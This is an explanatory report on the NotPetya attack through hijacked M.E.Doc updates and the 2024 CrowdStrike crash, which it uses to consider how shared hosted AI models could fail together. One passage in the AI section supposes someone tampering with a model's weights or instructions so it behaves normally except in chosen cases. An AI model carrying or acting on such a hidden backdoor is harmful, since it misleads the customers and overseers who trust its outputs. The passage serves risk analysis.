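# Global failures through single software vendors, from NotPetya to CrowdStrike, and what they imply for shared AI models

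## Vendors, updates and failures that strike many users at once

Most organisations run software written by other companies. The vendor, meaning the company that supplies the software, usually keeps updating it long after the sale. When one vendor serves thousands of organisations, a fault or attack at that vendor can stop many of them on the same day. The two best-known cases are the NotPetya attack in 2017 and the CrowdStrike accident in 2024.

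On 27 June 2017 computers across Ukraine, and within hours in many other countries, locked up and showed a demand for payment. Attackers had broken into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses use for tax filings, and had sent out malicious code through it that became known as NotPetya. The attack posed as ransomware but served mainly to disrupt, according to a British government statement reported by CNN (2018). The White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The World Economic Forum's *Systemic Cybersecurity Risk and role of the Global Community* (2022) puts the total damage at about $10 billion.

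On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a US security firm whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack, sent customers a small file of new detection settings. Windows computers that loaded it crashed to a blue error screen and could not restart properly, although no attacker was involved. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices. *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, reports that airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call lines failed. One member at the hearing cited an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix that the crash affected a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and cost $5.4 billion.

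Organisations send a growing share of their work through a few AI models run by a few companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million people using the leading AI systems every week. Could a fault, an attack or a decision at one of those companies hit its users at the same time, as the hijacked accounting update and the faulty security file did? Which features of those two failures have no counterpart in AI?

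### Why customers install updates unseen

An automatic update is a change to installed software that the vendor initiates. A small program on the customer's computer periodically contacts the vendor's servers, downloads whatever is new and installs it, often without the customer noticing. Many such programs first check a digital signature, which proves that the file comes from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't show whether the file works. It also gives little protection against a supply-chain attack, in which attackers reach their victims through software the victims trust, once the attackers can publish through the vendor's own channel.

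Customers install vendors' updates without checking them first because checking or delaying them is usually worse. Vendors mostly sell programs in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read, and few organisations employ anyone who could analyse them. Updates also arrive too often for most customers to check each one. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company released 10 to 12 content updates every day and sent each one to all customers in one session. A customer that delays an update remains exposed to any new method of attack the update would have stopped. Meyers also described a kind of herd immunity, in which an attack that Falcon stops at one customer helps to protect all the others. This shared protection is much of what customers pay for, but it depends on sending the same detection rules to everyone, so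 a faulty rule also reaches every customer.

*Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, calls testing updates before installation essential and adds that federal agencies do not always fix the problems their tests reveal. This advice suits large releases that arrive every few months, but it is hard to see how a hospital could follow it for updates that arrive a dozen times a day.

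CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run the sensor, the program on their computers, one or two releases behind the latest. CrowdStrike also staged the rollout of each release, sending it to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing went wrong. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the file of 19 July belonged to a separate stream, called Rapid Response Content. The company classed this content as configuration data, not code, so neither safeguard applied to it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the separate stream was meant to keep up with fast-changing threats without altering the code in the kernel.

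The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and runs underneath every ordinary program. If a word processor fails, Windows closes it and keeps running. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) points out that kernel code cannot fail and restart in that way, and a serious error there brings down the whole machine. Security vendors still work in the kernel because from there their software can see every new process and file, start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do, and resist an intruder who tries to switch it off. Meyers told Congress that securing an operating system without kernel access would be very difficult. Microsoft is more hopeful that vendors can do much of the work outside the kernel, and has moved some complex Windows functions, such as reading font files, out of it.

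### Common cause and cascade

A common cause is a single fault, attack or decision that makes many users fail at once. The term comes from reliability engineering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures in nuclear plants as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Nuclear engineers worry about them because plants rely on spares, and a second pump can't back up the first if the same flood or design error disables both.

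A cascade is the spread of a failure from those it hits first to others who depend on them. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA, 2020) describes it as a domino effect across firms connected by supply chains and computer networks. A cascade can also feed back on itself. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* gives the example of a power cut that takes down the internet, which causes further power cuts. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) also distinguishes common causes from cascades, and adds independent failures as a third category. Common causes and cascades both produce correlated failures, in which many users fail together more often than they would if each failed independently.

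A cascade spreads from one victim to the next over time, so disconnecting the first victims may spare the rest. Disconnection doesn't help when the failure has a common cause, because the cause hits every user directly. Protection has to come earlier, either from the vendor catching the fault before it goes out or from users not all relying on the same thing.

NotPetya involved both a common cause and cascading failures. The malicious update was the common cause for the organisations that ran M.E.Doc. The code then copied itself from their computers across internal networks to machines that had never held the accounting program, including machines at the foreign headquarters of companies with an office in Ukraine. The disruption also spread through ordinary business. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military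 operation* (2018), and ports closed around the world, which delayed cargo for firms whose own computers still worked. Axios also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That figure probably reflects infected machines more than money, but it fits an attack that began with the users of one national accounting program and spread outwards.

The CrowdStrike crash began as a pure common-cause failure, in which each computer crashed because it received the same faulty file, and none spread the fault to another. According to CrowdStrike's review, the affected machines were Windows computers with a sensor from February 2024 or later that were online at some point between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC and received the file. A computer that was switched off for those 78 minutes started normally in the morning, even if every other machine in the office was down. Apple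 and Linux computers were unaffected. The cascade came afterwards, when airlines and hospitals that had lost their computers could not serve their passengers and patients.

The 8.5 million devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the size of the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run critical services. So the harm a vendor's failure can do depends less on the number of machines or users affected than on the services those users provide to others.

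Intent also matters less than one might expect. GAO notes that the crash, though an error, revealed weaknesses similar to those in the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised network management software that many US agencies used. A customer that lets a vendor change its computers at will is exposed both to the vendor's mistakes and to anyone who takes over the vendor's update system.

### How organisations use AI models

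An AI model like those behind today's chat assistants is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. Running a large model takes specialised chips that most organisations do not own, and the developers of many of the strongest models do not release the weights. Organisations therefore usually send requests over the internet to an AI provider, a company that runs models on computers it owns or rents, keeps the weights there, and sells access.

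Some customers do this through an API, which lets their own software call the provider's model. An insurer's program might send each new claim with an instruction to summarise it, then file the summary. Others buy a finished product, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or a note-taking feature inside a medical records system. The product's maker often calls some provider's API in turn, and the hospital that uses the feature may not know whose model it relies on. The provider may also depend on a cloud company, a data centre and common software libraries. Any component that several AI services rely on is a shared layer, and a fault in it can affect customers who believe they have nothing in common.

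A minority of users avoid hosted models by downloading a developer's published weights. An organisation's own copy stays the same until the organisation replaces it, and nobody can withdraw it overnight. Everyone who downloaded the weights still shares any flaw in them. Many organisations also pay a hosting company to run such models, which brings back much of the dependence that downloading was supposed to remove.

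The World Economic Forum distinguishes common cause risks, where many organisations use the same hardware or software, from shared service risks, where they use the same cloud provider or platform. CrowdStrike's customers faced the first kind, because each had its own copy of the same program. Customers of a hosted AI model face the second, which leaves them with less control. An update to M.E.Doc or Falcon had to reach the customer's computer, where the customer could in principle have blocked it. The provider of a hosted model changes the weights, or the filters and standing instructions around them, on its own servers, and the customer's next request goes to the changed system. The customer has no update to block or postpone, and its results may change even when its own software has not.

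Some customers, however, can stay on a fixed version of a model. Many providers offer dated versions alongside a general name that always points to the newest one. A customer that asks for a dated version should keep getting the same weights until the provider retires them. Falcon customers could similarly keep their sensors a release behind, but those who did so in 2024 still received the faulty file, because their version setting did not cover that kind of change. A dated model name may likewise fix the weights but leave the provider free to change the filters, the hardware or the software that runs the model. Buyers of finished products often cannot choose a version.

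Hosted AI is easier to repair than security software after a bad update. The model runs outside the customer's kernel, so its failure does not stop a computer from starting, and the provider can undo a bad change for everyone from its own servers. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the first repairs to crashed machines needed a person at the keyboard. Reversing a change to a model does not, however, correct the claims the model has already misread or the faulty code it has already written.

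### Four ways a shared AI dependency can fail

The simplest failure is that the model becomes unavailable. This can happen because of a fault at the provider or in a shared layer, or because the provider withdraws the model, perhaps on a government's orders. Customers find out at once, and those with a fallback (another model, system or manual procedure) can switch to it.

A provider can also make a model worse through a change made in good faith, just as CrowdStrike did harm in July 2024 with an update to its detection file. The affected computers crashed visibly and all at once, but a model that has become slightly worse at reading dates on invoices keeps answering in the same confident prose. Each customer may then spend weeks looking for the mistake in its own software.

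For a shared AI model, the counterpart of NotPetya is tampering. An outsider or a disloyal employee alters the weights, the training data, the standing instructions or a library the service depends on, and the result reaches customers through a channel they trust. NotPetya's makers wanted disruption, so their victims knew of the attack within minutes. Someone who tampers with a model may want it to behave normally except in a few chosen cases.

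The last possibility is that a model is wrong in the same way as its substitutes, which has no real precedent in 2017 or 2024. Suppose a bank has one provider's model assess loan applications and a second provider's model check the results. If the two learned from much the same text by much the same methods, they may misjudge the same applicants, and the bank will take their agreement for confirmation. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, treat this as a separate level of risk. At their first level, wide adoption of a single model creates a monoculture, in which many users run the same system and one flaw shows up in hiring, lending and content moderation together. At their second, several models with similar training data or designs fail together. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* adds that a minor defect in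 a foundation model, a general model that companies adapt for many purposes, can spread to every product built on it. Both works argue from how the industry builds its models, which does not establish how often different models make the same mistake. The value of a second provider depends on that frequency. A second provider can cover for an outage, a bad change or tampering at the first, provided the two do not depend on the same shared layer, but it offers no protection against an error that both models make.

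## How a hijacked accounting update spread NotPetya

NotPetya spread through updates to M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program made by the Ukrainian company Intellect Service. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, estimated that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used it too. Andrew Powell, who became head of information security at the shipping company Maersk a year after the attack, told a conference in 2019 that Ukraine essentially requires companies doing business there to use the program, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, a report of the same talk, calls it a de facto standard, which is probably more accurate if a fifth of Ukrainian businesses didn't use it. Either way, a multinational's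 accountants in Ukraine had little choice of vendor, and its security staff at headquarters may never have heard of the program.

### How the attackers took over the updates

Two days after the attack, M.E.Doc's maker let investigators from Cisco Talos into its servers and logs. They found that the attackers had stolen an administrator's login and could change the settings of the update server. Talos and the Slovak security firm ESET (2017) also found a hidden page on the vendor's web server that gave remote control to anyone with the right password. The page's file dated from 31 May, but the attackers had been inside longer. Server logs from April and May might have shown how they first got in, but Talos did not have them.

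ESET examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and found the same altered module in at least three, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The module was a normal part of the program to which the attackers had added a backdoor, a hidden function that let them control any computer running it. ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have done this without M.E.Doc's source code, the human-readable text from which programmers build the software. A full installation took up about 1.5 gigabytes, and ESET could not rule out further backdoors in it.

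The backdoor first collected information that identified whose computer it was on. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official identification number, which M.E.Doc stores because tax filings need it. One computer could hold several of these numbers, since an accountant may keep the books of several firms. The altered module collected all the numbers it found, along with email usernames and passwords. The attackers could therefore identify each organisation and decide what to do with it.

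The backdoor attached this information to M.E.Doc's ordinary update requests and picked up commands from the vendor's server in the replies. The infected computer never had to contact an unfamiliar address, so anyone watching the customer's network would have seen what looked like an accounting program checking for updates. The commands could copy files from the computer or install and run new programs on it.

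For weeks before NotPetya, the attackers could spy on or sabotage any customer who had installed an altered version of the accounting software. ESET suspected that they had used this access quietly against selected targets. Releasing NotPetya meant giving up the access, because an attack on that scale was bound to lead investigators to the update server. Talos concluded, with moderate confidence, that the attackers would not have done this unless they already had something similar or could easily get it.

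### The clean update of 17 May

The attackers had tried something like NotPetya once before. On 18 May 2017 ransomware called XData appeared on computers in Ukraine just after M.E.Doc had run on them. It could spread inside a company's network with stolen passwords, much as NotPetya later did, but it infected few machines and drew little attention. ESET at first assumed the attackers had tricked individual users into opening it.

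After studying the updates, ESET offered a different explanation. The vendor had released an update without the altered module on 17 May, the day before the attackers sent out the XData ransomware. ESET hypothesized that most customers had installed this update by then, unknowingly removing the backdoor. It had not examined the vendor's server, and it had earlier suggested that XData might have been a test. But the hypothesis fits the dates well and accounts for the small number of infections.

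If ESET is right, the vendor's release schedule determined how much damage each attack did. The vendor issued seven clean updates between 17 May and 21 June, about one every five days. The third altered update went out on 22 June, and ESET lists no clean release before the attackers struck five days later. Another clean update on 26 June might have spared a large share of the victims.

The common advice to stay one version behind would have protected customers on some of these dates but not others. A customer who followed it would have been safe on 27 June, because the previous version, from 21 June, was clean. On 18 May that customer would still have been running the altered version of 15 May, while those who updated promptly no longer had the backdoor. Delaying an update helps only if somebody discovers the problem during the delay, and nobody discovered this backdoor until after the attack.

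### The release on 27 June

At about 09:00 UTC, noon in Ukraine, someone logged in to the update server with the administrator's stolen login details. Talos found that the intruder changed the server's settings to forward customers' update requests to a machine the attackers had rented. That machine was in France, according to *Summary* (Fry and Rebo, 2020), an account of the later US criminal charges. Customers' computers continued to contact their usual address. Log entries show the diversion between 09:12 and 12:31, and Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those hours. The intruder then restored the original settings, and somebody wiped the rented machine the same evening.

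During those three hours and twenty minutes, computers with the backdoor received a command to install and run NotPetya. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack on Maersk compiled from public sources, describes NotPetya as lying dormant on customers' machines from 22 June. The analyses by Talos and ESET indicate instead that the update of 22 June installed only the backdoor and that NotPetya arrived on the 27th, so customers could not have found it on their machines before then.

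Ukraine's cyber police confirmed that the attack affected more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine alone. The attackers had the companies' identification numbers and could have limited the attack to chosen organisations, but neither Talos nor ESET reports any sign that they did.

### How one office could infect a whole company

After infecting one computer in an office, NotPetya spread mainly by logging in to others on the same network with passwords collected from the first computer's memory. It could also exploit a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March 2017, but Gofman, a security researcher at Microsoft, found that it did so only where the passwords had failed. Fry and Rebo trace the code that exploited the flaw to the US National Security Agency, from which a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak a few weeks before NotPetya, had used the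 same flaw.

Installing the March patch closed only one of the two routes. If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected computer, NotPetya could take the administrator's password and use it on every machine that accepted it, patched or not. This probably happened at Maersk. According to Idaho National Laboratory, an administrator logged in to the company's infected server in Ukraine on 26 June, the day before the release.

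WannaCry had searched the open internet for vulnerable computers, but NotPetya used the Windows flaw only against machines on the local network. It could still reach companies outside Ukraine because, as ESET found, those affected had private network connections to branches or business partners in the country. Multinationals connect their offices this way so that staff can use the same login and files everywhere and headquarters can manage distant computers. Over such a connection, a server in Copenhagen can be as easy to reach as one in the same building, so a program with an administrator's password can spread from office to office unless the company puts barriers between them.

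Investigators disagree about whether the attackers meant NotPetya to spread as far as it did. ESET believed the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread, while Talos counted organisations that chose to do business with Ukraine among the targets. The damage in Russia favours ESET's reading. Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) lists Russia and Ukraine as the countries hit especially hard, and a Russian operation is unlikely to have targeted Russian companies. The attackers may still have expected and accepted some damage abroad.

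### Why paying the ransom could not work

An infected computer restarted and showed what looked like a routine disk check. Meanwhile, NotPetya was encrypting the data so that nobody could read it without the right key. The computer then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin in exchange for that key.

With working ransomware, the victim pays and sends the criminals a code from the screen, which contains, in scrambled form, what they need to work out that machine's decryption key. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky reported in Securelist's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* that the code NotPetya displayed was random characters, so the attackers could not use it to work out the key. ESET also found that the key contained characters the ransom screen did not accept, so a victim could not have entered it even if the attackers had supplied it.

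Careless programming could explain some of this, since ESET found mistakes in how NotPetya encrypted files. But earlier that year, Talos had seen attackers in Ukraine try a data-erasing program and switch to ransomware only when security software blocked it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also concluded that NotPetya's makers had not designed it to let files be decrypted, according to Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*.

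Adam Banks, a senior technology executive at Maersk during the attack, recalled in 2025 that Microsoft had managed to break NotPetya's encryption on the company's computers, Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports. But each machine needed separate treatment, and Maersk had tens of thousands of them.

### What happened at Maersk

Maersk is a Danish company that carries about a fifth of the world's trade. Its leaders have spoken about the attack more openly than most victims, so its case is the best example of the damage an update to one office's tax software could do. Their accounts differ in places, and some were given years later.

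NotPetya entered Maersk through its office in Odessa, according to Powell. Idaho National Laboratory reports that it spread through the company's network in seven minutes and had encrypted the infected computers within about an hour. Banks first heard of trouble from the operations centre in Britain, where staff noticed that some parts of the business were not starting their day and others were suddenly logging off. No one understood what NotPetya was until it had spread across the company. Banks ordered a shutdown of the whole network, which took six to eight hours.

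In Copenhagen, only 8 of 3,492 computers still worked. The office telephones ran over the same network, so they failed too, and Banks sent his assistant to write down phone numbers on paper. Across the whole company, Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

The attack hit Maersk's container line, its port terminals and its logistics firm, Damco. Cranes and entrance gates had problems at 17 terminals. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, though the Los Angeles Times reports that the one in Los Angeles stayed shut from 27 June to 1 July. Skou said the ships themselves sailed normally, but Idaho National Laboratory adds that the computers they used to communicate with ports had trouble. Maersk no longer knew what was in its containers or where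 they should go, so staff checked them by hand, one at a time. Medicines that could spoil were a particular worry.

Powell said that before the attack Maersk had treated its ports, ships and containers as critical and its computers as support. In its *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017), Maersk expected the attack to reduce its results by $200 million to $300 million. The attack and recovery cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue, Banks later said.

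### A power cut in Lagos

Maersk's Linux computers, mainframes and data storage network escaped infection because they did not run Windows. Skou said the company lost no data. But the catalogue of what each backup contained was on an infected server, and staff could not yet log in to most of the systems they needed.

The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft service that lists a company's users and computers and controls what each may do. Without it, staff cannot log in to a rebuilt Windows network. Maersk had no offline copy. It kept copies in several places and had assumed that they would never all fail together, but they all ran on connected Windows servers, and NotPetya could destroy every one it reached.

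One copy of the directory was intact. A power cut had taken the server in the Lagos office off the network before the attack and kept it off, for 48 hours by Banks's account. A local administrator removed the hard drive and carried it to Denmark. Banks estimated that the copy shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks. Even so, restoring the directory took nine days. Powell thought this was far too long and that a company should aim for one day.

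Banks decided to have his teams erase the infected Windows systems and reinstall everything from a fresh copy instead of cleaning them. He believed this saved another eight to ten days compared with waiting for antivirus companies to find a remedy. The plan almost failed because no shop had enough USB sticks to supply Maersk's offices. Microsoft, IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte sent the new software over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks. Maersk bought laptops in high-street shops and taught sales staff to set up computers, leaving its engineers free for harder work. Employees organised much of this on WhatsApp, using their own phones.

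Maersk had told customers and suppliers about the attack at once, and Banks credited that openness with bringing in outside help, including cloud engineers on loan from companies that NotPetya had not affected. He remembered 10,000 extra people coming from Deloitte and IBM. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* mentions a team of more than 130, so his figure probably includes people who did much smaller jobs in local offices.

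Published recovery times run from ten days to three months. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the shortest when he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*.

| What was working again | Time taken | Reported by |
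|---|---|---|
| Cargo handling at affected terminals | Up to 2 days (4 in Los Angeles) | Los Angeles Times |
| Active Directory | 9 days | Dark Reading |
| Servers, PCs and applications reinstalled | 10 days | ITPro |
| Global applications and some business functions | 13 days | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Normal business, according to the chief executive | 2 weeks | Los Angeles Times |
| The entire technology estate | 5 weeks | Deloitte |
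| The business fully back online | 3 months | Infosecurity Magazine |

Most of these figures can be true together, because a company can move containers long before it has rebuilt every system. Skou and Snabe also had investors and customers to reassure, and Deloitte was describing its own work. Banks's three months is the safer guide for a company planning its own recovery, though Maersk would have needed longer without the power cut in Lagos.

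### Who was responsible

Within three days, ESET linked the attack to a group it called TeleBots, because the tools and methods resembled those in earlier attacks on Ukrainian banks and other institutions. Governments took longer to assign blame. In February 2018 the UK Foreign Office blamed the Russian military in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, citing the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that it was almost certainly responsible. The White House also blamed the Russian military and described NotPetya as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. The Australian government blamed Russia in *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. These statements gave very little evidence for their conclusions, and Russia rejected the accusation.

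In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) names the Main Centre for Special Technologies, also known as Unit 74455, and links it to attacks on Ukraine's power grid as well as to NotPetya.

On 15 October 2020, a US grand jury charged six officers of that unit with conspiracy, computer hacking and other crimes. Prosecutors accuse four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of NotPetya (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*). The indictment, as Fry and Rebo summarise it, describes the same sequence that Talos and ESET had worked out, from the three altered updates to the diverted requests on 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution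 Day. Prosecutors also allege that Andrienko and Pliskin celebrated afterwards.

The Justice Department lists Telebots among the names researchers use for Unit 74455, so ESET's early technical analysis and the later government investigations point to the same people. This makes the case against the unit stronger than it would be from the brief 2018 statements alone. The case against each officer rests on the indictment, and the department stresses that its charges are accusations and that all six are presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise.

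## How a faulty security update crashed 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 came from a mistake by the vendor's own programmers, unlike NotPetya, whose makers had spent months inside a vendor's servers. One part of CrowdStrike's software listed 21 values, but another part supplied only 20. The mistake was on customers' computers for almost five months and did no harm until a routine update required the missing value.

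### What the Falcon sensor does

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor records events such as a program starting or a file changing, keeps a history of them on the customer's machine, and compares current activity with patterns typical of intruders. A single event often looks innocent, but some sequences are suspicious, such as a document opening a command window that then downloads a program. When the sensor finds a match, it can alert the customer's security staff or stop the program immediately.

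The sensor does part of this work in the kernel because a program outside it would miss some attacks. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* of its kernel access gives the example of ransomware that encrypts files through a low-level Windows operation, which only kernel software can practically monitor. CrowdStrike also ships the same kernel sensor for every version of Windows it supports, back to Windows 7, so some functions that newer versions could handle outside the kernel stay inside it.

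The sensor also starts while the computer is booting, so that malware which loads early cannot deceive it. Drivers are programs that run in the kernel, and Windows lets approved security products load one of theirs before most others. Microsoft found four CrowdStrike drivers on an affected machine, one of which was in this early group. But a sensor that starts this early can also crash Windows at every restart, before the computer connects to the internet.

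### Program code and detection rules

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. The first is a new release, which contains program code. The company tests each release manually and automatically, and tries it on its own computers before rolling it out to customers in stages. It also runs the tests Microsoft requires and submits the results for certification.

Rapid Response Content, the stream that carried the faulty file, contains detection rules, which specify what the code already on the computer should look for. Engineers write each rule by filling in the fixed fields of a template built into the sensor's code. The rules are delivered in numbered "channel files", and a sensor component called the Content Interpreter reads the rules and applies them to events on the machine. The files have the same .sys ending as Windows drivers but contain no executable code.

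Before CrowdStrike sent out a rule, a program called the Content Validator checked that the rule matched the template's definition. The Stack pointed out that the company relied on this check instead of testing each update on real computers. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike vice president who testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security, said the validator had been in place for over a decade. At 10 updates a day, CrowdStrike would have sent out more than 36,000 updates in that time without such a crash.

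This record gave CrowdStrike good reason to trust rules that resembled earlier ones, but it was weaker evidence that a rule using a template in a new way would be safe. Although a rule contains no instructions of its own, it determines which part of the computer's memory the kernel code will read, so a bad rule can crash Windows just as bad code can.

### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

On 28 February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes. Windows programs use named pipes to pass data to one another, and intruders can use them to let parts of their malware communicate unnoticed. Channel File 291 carried the rules for this template.

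According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the code that collected information about each pipe supplied only 20 values. When programmers built the sensor, CrowdStrike's tools did not check that the two numbers matched.

A smaller, invented template shows how this could go unnoticed. It has three fields, for the name of the pipe, the program that created it and the user's account, but the code supplies only the first two values. Each field of a rule can hold either specific text or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The interpreter doesn't need to read a value if the rule has a wildcard in that field.

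| Rule | Pipe name | Program | User account (no value supplied) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | "report" | anything | anything | Works |
| Stress test | anything | anything | anything | Works |
| Rules of March and April | "backdoor" | "unknown.exe" | anything | Works |
| New rule of 19 July | "backdoor" | anything | "guest" | Crashes, because the interpreter tries to read a third value |

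CrowdStrike ran 12 fixed automated test cases on every version of Windows it supported. The tests confirmed that the sensor collected the right data and raised the right alerts. But every rule in the test file had a wildcard in its 21st field, so running the cases on more versions of Windows could not expose the fault.

On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test to see whether the new template would slow down or destabilise a computer. The test used a rule that matched any possible value. Such a rule produces the heaviest load, but it is also the least likely to reveal that a value is missing.

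CrowdStrike sent customers the first real rule the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April. All four worked, again because they had a wildcard in the 21st field. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike listed these deployments among its reasons for trusting the July update, but because all four succeeded under the same condition, they were hardly better evidence than one.

The validator did not catch the fault either, because it checked rules against the template's definition, which listed more fields than the code supplied. The form engineers used to write rules was based on the same definition, so it offered them a 21st field that looked as usable as the others. The validator then approved what they had entered.

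Two other safeguards guarded against different problems. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) of possible tampering explains that the sensor checks that it is connected to a genuine CrowdStrike server and that nobody has altered the file. The July file passed these checks because it was genuine. Microsoft's certification process tested each sensor release with the channel files that existed at the time, so it could not cover a rule that engineers wrote months later.

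### How the missing value crashed Windows

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file with two more rules for named pipes, one of which had specific text in its 21st field. A computer that received the file crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, which happens often in normal use.

The sensor had prepared a list of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text about the pipe. To apply the new rule, the interpreter read the 21st position, just past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It then treated the unrelated number it found there as an address and tried to read text from that address.

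Before using an address, the code checked that the address was not zero, which usually marks an empty entry. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the stray number was not zero, so the code tried to use it as an address, but there was no valid memory there. CrowdStrike had also designed the interpreter to recover from errors in rules, but according to Windows' description of this kernel error, the normal programming method for catching errors cannot intercept it. Windows stopped the computer and showed the blue screen.

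Meyers compared the event to moving a chess piece to a square that is not on the board. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a page of advice for customers, describes it as an update that provided 21 fields to a sensor expecting 20. According to the fuller account in the root cause analysis, the earlier rules also had 21 fields, but the July rule was the first to need a real value for the last one. The Hub's description makes the July file sound longer than its predecessors.

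An attacker probably could not have used the mistake to take over a computer. CrowdStrike and two outside security firms found that the code only compared the misread value with a pattern, and never wrote anything to memory or ran anything as a result.

Out-of-bounds reads are an old and common mistake. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failures, notes that they ranked sixth in a 2024 list of common software weaknesses. The paper compares the crash with a 2025 Google Cloud outage, in which a policy update triggered a memory fault introduced by a recent program release. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company blamed an outage affecting 74 countries on a defect that had been dormant since July. Release tests can easily miss such defects because the data that will trigger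 them may not exist yet.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC, shortly after midnight in New York and early in the afternoon in Sydney. It replaced the file with a good version at 05:27. A computer that had received the bad file was safe if it was still running when the replacement arrived.

Computers that had already crashed were much harder to update. The faulty file was still on their disks, so the sensor loaded it again when they restarted. Windows then crashed again, usually before the sensor could download the replacement. Many machines kept crashing and restarting until somebody intervened.

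Microsoft's *KB5042421*, its repair instructions for Windows 10 and 11, mentions customers whose computers recovered after several restarts, presumably because the new file arrived before the computer could crash again. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting because a wired connection starts considerably faster than Wi-Fi.

Microsoft did not explain how it had arrived at its estimate of 8.5 million computers, published on 20 July, but crash reports provide a lower limit. More than 4 million reports came from over 2 million machines on 19 July, up from none the day before, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage*. Only some customers share such reports with Microsoft, so the true numbers were higher.

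### Repairing one computer at a time

The basic repair was to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that loads only essential drivers, and delete the faulty file. Microsoft told users to hold down the power button, work through several recovery menus, open a command window, go to CrowdStrike's folder, delete every file whose name began with "C-00000291", and restart. An experienced technician could do this quickly, but most users had never seen these menus.

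Technicians normally fix office computers over the network, using software that runs inside Windows. That was impossible on computers where Windows would not stay running. heise's *CrowdStrike outages* called the need for physical access the main reason the damage was so severe. At ten minutes a machine, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would have taken about 1.4 million hours of work. Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi told the House hearing that getting the right technician to a site in a rural area could take days.

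Disk encryption slowed the work further. Many organisations use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles a drive so that a thief cannot read it. The computer can often unlock the drive automatically when it starts normally, but starting in safe mode may require a separate recovery key for that machine, because a thief might also try safe mode.

Organisations usually store these keys centrally, and the outage had also made some of those systems inaccessible. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that some customers could not readily retrieve their keys because of the outage. Maersk had a similar problem in 2017, when the catalogue of its backups was on an infected server.

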